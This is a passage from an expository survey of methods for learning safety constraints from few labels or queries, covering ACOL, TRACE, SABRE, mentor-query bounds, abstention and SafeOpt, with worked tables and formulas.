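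The learner therefore learns one region's boundary to a set accuracy before it looks for another region. This addresses the failure that Cohn and colleagues observed with their two triangles.

Chen and Fuge prove a bound on misclassification loss that does not depend on the number of queries, but it covers only the region explored so far. The classifier also assumes that points within a certain distance of each other tend to have the same label. An unsafe pocket much narrower than that distance has little effect on the labels around it, so the search can miss it. This kind of exploration is better at finding additional safe regions of a reasonable size than at ruling out small unsafe ones.

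### Finding the best safe option

A manufacturer choosing among fifty controllers will install only one. It needs to know that this one is safe and that no better one is safe, but it doesn't need to classify all the other forty-nine. Lindner and colleagues base their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), on this difference.

Each option has a list x of d numbers that describe it, such as how well it keeps to a target speed and how close it comes to other cars. Its reward θ·x is a weighted sum of these numbers with known weights θ. Its constraint value φ·x is another weighted sum, with unknown weights φ. The option is safe if this value is zero or less, and lower values mean a larger safety margin. Each query returns the constraint value of one option plus random noise. Since all options share the same weights, a query about one usually gives information about others.

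Suppose the vacuum cleaner has five cleaning programs, and the learner has these bounds on the safety margin:

| Program | Floor cleaned per hour | Bounds on the margin | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m² | −9 to −2 cm | rejects it as unsafe |
| 2 | 44 m² | −3 to 5 cm | keeps it open |
| 3 | 40 m² | 1 to 8 cm | records it as safe |
| 4 | 35 m² | −4 to 6 cm | drops it, as program 3 is better |
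| 5 | 20 m² | 2 to 9 cm | records it as safe |

ACOL drops program 4, because even if it is safe, nobody would choose it over program 3. A learner that maps the whole boundary would still have to determine whether program 4 is safe. For ACOL, only program 2 remains open. ACOL next makes the queries that most reduce the uncertainty about program 2, and these may well be about a different program. When no option is open, ACOL returns the best one it has recorded as safe.

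Lindner and colleagues also prove how many queries any method needs. With noise of variance 1 and an allowed failure probability δ, the expected number is at least

2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · max ‖x‖² / (φ·x)².

The maximum covers only options whose reward is at least that of the best safe option. The numerator ‖x‖² depends on how the learner divides its queries among the options. Dividing it by the total number of queries gives the variance of the estimate for x. The denominator is the squared distance of x from the safety limit, so options close to the limit take more queries to classify as safe or unsafe.

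The proof is based on the two ways the answer could be wrong. The supposed best option could be unsafe, or an option with a higher reward could be safe. The learner has to rule out both. The safety of options with lower rewards doesn't affect either case, so those options don't appear in the formula.

In the worst case, the max term is d/C², where C is the smallest distance of any option from the limit. Distinguishing a value of C from zero through noise of size 1 takes on the order of 1/C² readings. If the options are linearly independent, readings on one give no information about the others, so the learner has to do this d times. With d = 8 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3,400 queries for C = 0.1 and about 13,600 for C = 0.05. A single option near the limit can account for most of the queries, and the manufacturer can't know in advance whether there is one.

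ACOL matches this worst case up to logarithmic factors and does better on easier problems. In one test, adding features that had no bearing on the relevant part of the boundary increased the number of queries for methods that sampled evenly or reduced uncertainty about every option, but not for ACOL. In another test, with ten options on a line, a learner that avoided violations by trying only options it already knew to be safe needed far more queries than one that could try anything.

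### A simulated driving test

Lindner and colleagues applied the algorithm to a simulated three-lane road with one other car. The known reward was for driving at a target speed. The unknown constraint combined penalties for leaving the road, reversing, speeding and coming too close to the other car, with smaller penalties for poor position in the lane. The learner chose among precomputed controllers and received only yes-or-no answers.

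ACOL needed about 100,000 answers to find the best safe controller with its guarantee intact, and the other methods with guarantees needed more. About 1,000 answers were enough when narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals replaced the theoretical ones. At five seconds per answer, this reduces the answering time from about 139 hours to 83 minutes.

The tuned version has no guarantee. It always found the right controller when the intervals were wider than a certain value, but identifying that value required knowing the right controller, which a manufacturer with a new car doesn't know. If the intervals are too narrow, the learner stops early and may recommend an unsafe controller, with nothing in its output to show the mistake.

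The answers also came from a simulation rather than from people. It drew each answer at random, with a probability that changed linearly with the constraint value. If the limit is zero, the simulation answers correctly only 52.5% of the time for a controller whose value is 0.05 away from it. A person who judges consistently would need to be asked each question far fewer times, though repeating a question wouldn't correct that person's mistakes.

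### Constraint or penalty?

A designer could also leave out the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for unsafe behaviour. The learner would then maximise θ·x − λφ·x, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues compare the two approaches in three driving scenarios:

| Scenario | With the penalty tuned for the first scenario | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to a target speed | drives safely | drives safely |
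| Pull over to the right instead | doesn't complete the task, as the penalty is too strong | pulls over safely |
| Keep to the speed, but three vehicles block the road | tries to drive between them, as the penalty is too weak | stops before the blockage |

The same penalty was too strong for one change and too weak for the other. The researchers then searched for a suitable λ for each scenario. Even the smallest λ that gave a safe result earned less reward than the constraint, which needed no tuning.

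The comparison supports expressing safety as a constraint when the task may change. Both sides used the true constraint weights, so it doesn't show that a constraint learned from a few labels would carry over equally well. A learned constraint could have been wrong about the blocked road if no earlier query had involved anything like it.

### Rankings and selections

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests two types of questions whose answers can carry more. In the first, the person sees several items, picks the most extreme and labels it. In the second, the person ranks all the items and marks where the positive ones end. With four items, the first has 8 possible answers and the second has 120, so an answer carries at most 3 bits in the first case and nearly 7 in the second.

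To use such answers, the learner needs a model of how people give them. The researchers use an existing neural network to represent each item as a list of numbers, and look for a flat boundary in that space. They assume that an item's perceived score rises linearly with its signed distance from the boundary, plus noise. They found roughly this pattern for the sentiment of words, the beauty of photographs and the apparent age of faces. An item that people rank higher is therefore probably farther toward the positive side. The learner uses the rankings to update its estimate of the boundary, then shows items for which the plausible boundaries predict different answers.

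The main test was to learn which words have a positive meaning. The researchers simulated the answers from scores that people had given earlier, and timed real people answering each type of question. Multiplying the number of answers by the time for each gives the total:

| Question | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
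| Pick the most positive or most negative of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Rankings cut the number of answers by 85%, but they take so long that selections are slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore also let the learner choose the question expected to yield the most information per second, which cut total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. The trade-off changes if the oracle is a crash simulation that takes an hour per design, because ranking four designs needs four simulations.

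Selections look promising for safety questions. If a person picks the most dangerous of four clips and calls it safe, that one answer labels all four as safe. But the 75% accuracy is far below what a safety boundary needs, and it comes from a test on words with a clear sentiment, which left out neutral ones such as "branch". In a safety problem, the counterparts of those neutral words would be the cases beside the boundary.

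### Preferences with a reason

Many systems, including the method of Xie and colleagues, learn from pairwise comparisons. A comparison alone can't locate a safety limit, because both motions may be safe or both may be unsafe.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, add a question about safety. Their test case is a simulated racing car that should stay off the grass. They train a world model on 600 recorded drives. A person then drives in the world model for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose, and the method cuts these drives into short clips. For each pair of clips, the person says whether each is safe and, only if both are, which is better.

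The method turns each answer into a target for the probability that the first clip is better. The target is 1 if only the first clip is safe and 0 if only the second is. If both are safe, the target is 0.75 when the person prefers the first and 0.25 when they prefer the second. It is 0.5 if the clips are equally good or both unsafe. A safety violation therefore affects a reward model fitted to these targets more than slow driving does.

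Labelling 500 pairs took the person about 66 minutes, compared with 59 for plain preferences. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences. It also slowed down in bends and scored lower than with plain preferences that allowed ties. For the same feedback time, plain preferences led to better driving than simple labels such as "good" and "unsafe", but they didn't clearly reduce the time on the grass. The safety improvement therefore came from the added yes-or-no questions.

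However, the reward model doesn't capture everything the person says about safety. Two unsafe clips get the same target as two equally good ones, so the model doesn't learn from such a pair that both are unacceptable. And because the model produces a reward rather than a limit, the car can still trade safety for speed, as with the penalties in the driving scenarios above.

Wrong answers about safety did much more damage than wrong answers about quality. Randomly changing 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe made the car drive only a little worse. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the method tolerated error rates of up to about 10% and broke down beyond 15%. Someone with limited time to check answers should therefore use it on the pairs with an unsafe clip.

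Kazantzidis and colleagues also compared ways of producing the clips. An earlier method, ReQueST, computes each clip to make its label as informative as possible, which took more than three minutes per clip. For the best model, the person would have had to wait four hours for 75 clips. Clips from the person's own five minutes of driving were more varied and gave a higher score with fewer labels (2,205 instead of 3,675). The difference in score was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), but using these clips greatly reduced the waiting time. A person who understands the task may therefore be able to provide good examples to label, as well as the labels.

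### Rules over discrete choices

Some safe sets consist of combinations of discrete choices, so they have no distance measure and no smooth boundary. *Interactive constraint acquisition* learns the rules for such combinations from yes-or-no answers. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules and shows the oracle complete or partial combinations. If the oracle accepts a combination, the learner deletes every candidate rule that the combination breaks. If the oracle rejects it, at least one of the broken rules must be real, and the learner asks about smaller combinations to find out which.

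Suppose a laboratory has eight chemicals, and some pairs must not share a cabinet. The 28 possible pairs give 28 candidate rules. Only chemicals 3 and 6 react, and the chemist knows this but the learner doesn't.

| Question: may these share a cabinet? | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | no | at least one pair reacts |
| 1 to 4 | yes | no pair among the first four reacts |
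| 1 to 6 | no | 5 or 6 reacts with a lower number |
| 1 to 5 | yes | 6 reacts with one of 1 to 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 6 | no | 6 reacts with 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1, 2 and 6 | yes | 3 and 6 react |
| all except 6 | yes | every other reacting pair includes 6 |
| 4 to 8 | yes | no other pair reacts |

Eight questions settle all 28 pairs. Finding one forbidden pair among n items this way takes about 2 log₂ n questions, and the learner repeats the search for each further pair. Asking about many pairs at once saves questions, and it saves the most when few rules are real, because a single "yes" can then remove a large part of the list.

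As with CAL, this method works only if the list contains the true rules. Suppose chemicals 1, 6 and 7 are also dangerous, but only when all three are together. All eight answers would stay the same, since no combination that the chemist accepted contains all three. The learner would conclude that the three can share a cabinet, which is a false-safe error. Preventing this error would require adding the 56 possible rules about triples to the list and asking more questions.

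### Answers that name the broken rule

A chemist who rejects a cabinet could simply say "3 reacts with 6", which would replace the next five questions. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, study how much such explanations save, and what happens when the learner misunderstands them. Their algorithm, TRACE, adds one rule at a time:

1. Propose a candidate rule.
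2. Generate an output that obeys this rule and all rules accepted so far, and show it to the user.
3. If the feedback contradicts these rules, discard the new one.
4. If the rule survives a fixed number of outputs, accept it and propose the next.

One version of the algorithm uses the feedback only to detect contradictions and proposes rules at random. The other also extracts any rule the user names and tests that rule next. Even then, the algorithm accepts the rule only if it passes the test.

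The researchers compared the two versions on Mastermind, a game in which the player must find a hidden sequence of colours. The sequence had three positions, so there were three true rules, and the number of available colours determined the number of candidates.

| Candidate rules | Rules tested, contradictions only | Success | Rules tested, broken rule named | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 100% | 3.9 | 100% |
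| 18 | 18.8 | 100% | 4.8 | 100% |
| 30 | 29.4 | 98% | 6.8 | 100% |
| 45 | 45.4 | 88% | 10.5 | 100% |
| 60 | 50.8 | 74% | 18.1 | 99% |

These numbers are counts of rules, not answers. Testing one rule took up to 15 answers here, or fewer if a contradiction ended the test early. Without names, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. Unlike the chemical example, the first version is also not designed to halve the list, so its numbers are not the best possible with yes-or-no answers.

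The theoretical bounds follow a similar pattern but are looser. For H candidates, K true rules and failure probability δ, Li and colleagues prove that about H ln(2K/δ) tests are enough without names, and about (64/p)(K + ln(4/δ)) with them, where p is the chance that informative feedback reveals a missing rule. For K = 3, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the second formula gives 945 tests, however many candidates there are. By these bounds, names reduce the number of tests needed only when there are more than about 200 candidates, but in the experiment they already helped with nine.

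In a film recommendation task, the version with names succeeded in 73% of runs when it could show 20 recommendation lists, and in 86% when it could show 60. Language models that received the same feedback in their prompts reached at most 42% and 48%. When the researchers replaced half of the extracted rules with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded in 60% of runs at its default settings, down from 90%. A method that accepted every named rule at once fell from 23% to 8%. Testing a rule before accepting it thus protects against the kind of mistake that Xie and colleagues describe, in which one false answer permanently rules out the truth.

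This protection depends on detecting contradictions reliably. When a language model replaced fixed rules as the detector, the version without names found an acceptable list in 21% of runs, down from 57%. A safety application would also have to detect contradictions in free text, where the wording is less predictable than in a benchmark.

Learning the rules also doesn't ensure that a system follows them. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, TRACE accepted all the user's stated requirements in 84% of cases with the language model Qwen3-4B and in 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The final plan passed every check in 16% of cases with Qwen3-4B and in 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

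## Can an agent learn from yes-or-no labels without acting unsafely?

A robot learning on a real landing can't try a dangerous action, but it can ask about one without taking it. SABRE, an algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, relies on this. The robot takes a picture at a spot it knows is safe, and its owner later says whether driving on from there would also be safe.

The robot learns in *episodes*, separate runs of H steps each, where H is the *horizon*. It may use only policies that are safe under every candidate boundary in the version space, plus a fallback policy that it knows from the start is safe. If the true boundary is one of the candidates, all these policies are safe.

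A simpler learner would pursue the real reward, and would fall back and request a label whenever it reached a state with an undecided action. Bennett and colleagues see two problems with this. Nothing leads such a learner towards the undecided states, so nobody can say how fast the region of disagreement will shrink. The distribution of states may also change with every episode, so label bounds like CAL's don't apply. SABRE explores first and pursues the real reward only at the end:

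1. Find all policies that every surviving candidate calls safe, and keep this set fixed for the whole epoch.
2. Pay the robot a reward of 1 for each visit to a state where the candidates disagree about some action. Use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a permitted policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes.
4. Have the oracle label the undecided actions in the states that the robot visited, and discard every candidate that a label contradicts.
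5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start a new epoch with the enlarged set of permitted policies.
6. After H epochs, find the permitted policy that earns the most real reward.

Suppose a slow robot stops instantly and moves in steps of 10 cm. It knows that advancing towards the stairs is safe from 60 cm and unsafe from 10 cm, and it assumes a single threshold in between. In the first epoch it advances from 60 to 50 cm and must stop. The owner looks at the picture and answers that advancing from 50 cm is safe. In the second epoch the robot gets to 40 cm, and so on. After four epochs and four labels, it may advance from 20 cm, which brings it to 10 cm from the edge. This oracle answers only about states that the robot has visited, so the robot can't use bisection, which would start in the middle, and the known region grows by one step per epoch. H epochs are enough because an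 episode has H steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under its assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during or after training. This holds with certainty, however well the reinforcement learning algorithm works. If the algorithm performs poorly, the robot may not clean well, but it will still avoid the stairs.

The second guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is at most on the order of

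H⁴ · d_Π · θ² · d · log(1/δ) / ε + H · d_Π · n(ε/H², δ),

and the number of labels is at most on the order of

A · H² · d_Π · θ² · d · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ).

As before, d is the VC dimension of the candidates. The disagreement coefficient θ now has to hold for every safe policy and every step of an episode. The number of actions, A, appears because the oracle may have to judge each action in a given state. The term n(ε/H², δ) is the number of episodes the chosen reinforcement learning algorithm needs to come within ε/H² of the best possible reward.

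The *policy-cover dimension* d_Π measures how many policies the robot needs to explore. It is the smallest number of policies whose combined visits cover every part of the state space at least as often as any single permitted policy does. With S separate states, S policies are enough, one to reach each state.

The powers of H arise because small chances of meeting an undecided state add up. A robot that avoids an undecided state on a good policy's path may lose as much as H in reward, so the chance of meeting such a state must fall to about ε/H. These chances accumulate over the steps of an episode and over the epochs, so the proof requires an average of at most ε/(4H³) per step. Finding enough examples of such rare states takes on the order of H³/ε episodes per batch, or H⁴/ε over H epochs.

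The number of labels grows much more slowly because the oracle judges only undecided actions. As with CAL, the number of labels needed to halve the undecided share doesn't depend on ε, and the number of halvings grows with log(1/ε). The label count has two factors of H, one from the steps and one from the epochs.

Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound on labels by four and the first term of the bound on episodes by sixteen. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the bound on labels but multiplies that first term by ten. The second term can grow even faster. When Bennett and colleagues combine SABRE with the existing algorithm UCB-VI for a finite state space, the bound on episodes becomes proportional to H⁸/ε². These are upper bounds, so a particular problem may need far fewer episodes.

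### An experiment that meets the assumptions

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a simulated environment with 4 actions, a horizon of 5 and 21 hidden states. One path gives high reward but little variety, so the agent learns slowly from labels collected there. On a second path, the agent loses reward but learns quickly. A third path is unsafe, and a fourth is a safe dead end with no reward. The best possible return is 2.8.

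In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE first lost reward by exploring the second path and then found a nearly optimal policy. The oracle labelled about 0.2% of the state-action pairs the agent encountered, and the agent took no unsafe action in any run. Without any safety rule, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning.

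Bennett and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The true safety rule was linear in the agent's features, and the candidates were the linear rules. The simulation answered every query correctly, and one action was known to be safe everywhere. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees zero violations, so the result confirms that the program works as intended but doesn't test the assumptions. The experiment also compared SABRE only with PPO, so it doesn't show whether SABRE needs fewer labels than the simpler learner that asks whenever it gets stuck.

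The theorem doesn't explain why 7,000 episodes were enough, either. SABRE used PPO for steps 2 and 6, and PPO isn't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. With an algorithm that has this guarantee, the bound for this type of environment is proportional to H⁹S⁹A⁴/ε². For ε = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10²² episodes, even if all other factors equal 1.

Linear candidates also made it easy to find the region of disagreement. For each action, the program computed the highest and lowest safety scores that any rule consistent with the labels could give, and the action was undecided if the two scores had opposite signs. Neural networks don't allow an exact test like this, as Cohn and colleagues found with CAL.

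### When a certified action is unsafe

Now suppose an action consists of accelerating to a chosen speed and starting to brake at a chosen distance from the stairs. The learner assumes that a straight line in speed and distance separates safe from unsafe runs. But the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, from 30 cm at 0.6 metres per second, as before, to 83 cm at 1 metre per second.

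| Speed | Braking starts at | Distance needed | In fact | What the learner knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 10 cm | 13 cm | unsafe | labelled unsafe |
| 0.6 m/s | 32 cm | 30 cm | safe | labelled safe |
| 0.8 m/s | 54 cm | 53 cm | safe | every candidate says safe |
| 1.0 m/s | 76 cm | 83 cm | unsafe | every candidate says safe |

The four runs lie on one line, and a straight boundary can cross that line only once. After the first run is labelled unsafe and the second safe, every remaining candidate classifies the other two as safe. Although both labels were correct, SABRE would permit the last run without requesting its label, and the robot would need 7 cm more floor than it has. Adding the square of the speed as a feature would fix this case, but a richer class usually needs more labels, and the designer has to know that the feature is missing.

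Wrong labels are just as dangerous, because a single mistaken "safe" permanently rules out the true boundary, as in bisection. In the experiment, 0.2% of the pairs is about 70 labels if only the actions taken are counted, or about 280 if all four actions in each state are counted. If the owner had a 1% chance of answering each question wrongly, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong answer would be about 50% with 70 labels and 94% with 280. Some of these errors would only make the robot too cautious, but even those would invalidate the guarantee.

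A moving machine can reach states where no action is safe, so Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, don't assume that a safe fallback always exists. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, has to keep the rest of each episode safe with high probability. It assumes instead that there is a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, under which the state changes only by a limited amount per step. Policies close to this one may change the state a little more. The algorithm works out how far safety could deteriorate over the remaining steps and avoids any action that leaves too small a safety margin.

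LoBiSaRL also tolerates noisy labels, because it models the probability of a "safe" label instead of discarding candidates. It still assumes that this probability depends on a weighted sum of known features, which is a problem if the assumption is wrong. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists both SABRE and LoBiSaRL among the methods that rely on a known safe policy and on true labels for the states they visit. Whether LoBiSaRL relies on a known safe policy is debatable, but it does need to be given a conservative policy that behaves as assumed.

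### Asking a mentor during the run

SABRE is reset after every episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that is never reset but can ask a *mentor* for help. At each of T steps, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. If there are only two actions, such as "drive on" and "stop", each answer is again a single yes or no.

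A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe on input x. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities over all steps. If the probability is 99.99% at each step, the chance over 10,000 steps is only 37%. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

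The agent never observes μ, since the world shows only whether a catastrophe happened. It therefore has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs, and this requires an assumption that the paper calls *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action on input x. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave for a slightly different input x′, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, this is one percentage point.

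Whether the assumption holds depends on how one describes the inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor description, and a better one would place the two spots far apart.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

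Local generalisation alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some world where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

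The proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. Each section has one correct action, chosen independently of the others, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action carries no risk of catastrophe at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe is L/2 times the section's width. These risks are small enough to satisfy local generalisation.

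Suppose an agent runs for a million steps, with 10,000 sections and L = 1, and makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and about 900,000 inputs fall into them. The agent can only guess on those inputs, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were only as many sections as queries, the agent could ask once in each and learn everything. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 60% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time.

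### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The same paper also has a positive result. Suppose the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. Then the regret and the share of steps with a query can both approach zero. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and then does the following at each step:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
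2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for the nearest earlier input on which the mentor, when asked about an unfamiliar case, took that same action. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor now. If not, take the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the harm when they differ, because the mentor approved the same action for a similar input. For a single input variable and a million steps, the bound allows on the order of 100 wrong actions, each with a risk of about 0.0001 times L. For longer runs, it allows more wrong actions, but the risk allowed for each falls fast enough that the total risk still falls.

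The two theorems don't contradict each other because the first relies on a mentor whose correct action can switch freely from section to section. The class of such mentors has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit as T grows. The second theorem assumes a finite VC dimension d, which rules this out. For example, if the mentor follows a single threshold, learning that it lies near 0.3 determines the correct action in almost every section, including those where the agent never asked.

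However, the agent becomes independent very slowly. The share of steps on which it makes a query falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), and the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of input variables. The table shows both for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Input variables n | Share of steps with a query | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
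| 4 | 46% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

With four variables, reducing the query rate to 1% would take 10³⁶ steps. The result shows that such learning is possible, but nobody could use these rates to plan how much supervision a real robot needs.

Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too. Like SABRE, the algorithm must be given a class of rules that contains the true one.

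### Getting something done as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe and also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when its actions permanently change what happens next. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under similar assumptions.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of learning safely with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can choose reliably. Some earlier definitions of regret avoid the problem by judging the agent only on the states it reaches. An agent that has made the wrong choice then counts as successful, because every action is equally bad from that point on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare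 the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path.

The proof splits the regret into how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those states. Both parts stay small if the agent avoids catastrophe for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that regret approaches zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

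The guarantee still requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and the paper acknowledges that recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. It describes the rates as only barely better than asking at a constant rate when there are many variables. It suggests that recorded data could replace many of the questions.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor isn't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations and can follow it or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for following the policy changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input.

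Liaw and Plaut first show that caution is necessary. If extreme inputs are so common that the average distance from the origin is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution is not always enough. If every input is at distance T, acting once could lose about L · T, while never acting could miss a reward of 1 at every step. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so no algorithm can make its average regret approach zero in both cases.

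Their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small cubes and acts in each one until the evidence shows that this does more harm than good. It therefore makes mistakes on purpose, but only where the loss can't exceed roughly L · ln T. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret approaches zero. Unlike SABRE, which rules out every unsafe action, this algorithm accepts small losses in order to learn. It also needs numerical rewards, because an "unsafe" label doesn't include the amount of harm done.

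In simulations with a single input variable and up to 500,000 steps, the cautious algorithm did well in all four scenarios. A standard algorithm did well in three but failed badly in the fourth, where extreme inputs were common and acting on them was harmful. The cautious algorithm always abstains beyond a certain distance, even if acting would be harmless, and about 5% of inputs in the fourth scenario lie beyond that distance.

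Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested abstention in language models that use software tools. They gave 12 models 144 tasks, such as transferring money or opening a smart lock, with instructions that left out something important. When the prompt told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised the safety score by 0.17.

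The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Telling a model to quit helps only if it recognises when it should, and the method doesn't guarantee that. The tasks were designed to be risky and ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the same models would quit ordinary tasks. A language model simulated the tools, and Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the models tested, scored the results.

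## How safe is exploration that relies on a smoothness assumption?

If an instrument measures the safety margin as a number, an agent can experiment on the real machine without asking anyone first, because a large margin at one point is evidence that nearby points are also safe. How far that evidence extends depends on how smoothly the margin changes, which the agent has to assume in advance.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have since used it and its variants to tune drone controllers and deep brain stimulation. It looks for the best setting of a machine without ever trying a setting whose margin is below the limit. In the simplest version, one number measures both performance and safety. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the steps:

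1. Start from at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all measurements so far and compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin at every setting.
3. Permit a new setting if the lower bound at some permitted setting is high enough to vouch for it.
4. Among the permitted settings, find those that could be the best one and those that could make further settings permissible.
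5. Measure the most uncertain of these and return to step 2.

### One expansion by hand

Step 3 uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the margin can change. With a safety limit of zero, the algorithm permits a setting x′ if

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0

for some permitted setting x, where ℓ(x) is the lower bound there.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner drives towards the real stairs at full speed and measures how much floor is left when it stops. The true margin is the distance at which braking starts minus 30 cm. The engineer doesn't know this, but is sure that the margin changes by at most 2 cm for each centimetre of change in that distance, so L = 2. The readings happen to be exact, and the lower bound is always 2 cm below the reading. The robot first tests a distance of 90 cm, then always tests the shortest distance it may use.

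| Braking starts at | Reading | Lower bound | Distance it vouches for | Shortest distance now permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 60 cm | 58 cm | 29 cm | 61 cm |
| 61 cm | 31 cm | 29 cm | 14.5 cm | 46.5 cm |
| 46.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 14.5 cm | 7.3 cm | 39.3 cm |
| 39.3 cm | 9.3 cm | 7.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 35.6 cm |

Each measurement halves the distance between the robot and the 32 cm mark, where the lower bound reaches zero. Unlike bisection, this method never takes a measurement on the unsafe side.

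Overestimating L slows exploration. With L = 10, the robot would still be at 39 cm after 20 measurements. An underestimate can destroy the robot. With L = 0.5, it would classify 116 cm as safe after the first reading, so it could start braking at the top step and fall.

### Safe regions that exploration never reaches

The *reachable safe set* contains every setting that a learner can certify as safe, step by step, from its starting points. It can be much smaller than the true safe set, and SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee of finding the best setting applies only within the reachable set.

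If L is correct, the learner cannot cross a strip of unsafe braking distances that separates two safe regions. A reading high enough for the lower bound to certify a point beyond the strip would also certify every point on the way, including the unsafe ones. No reading can be that high, because the bound is valid. With several variables, the learner may find a safe way around the strip.

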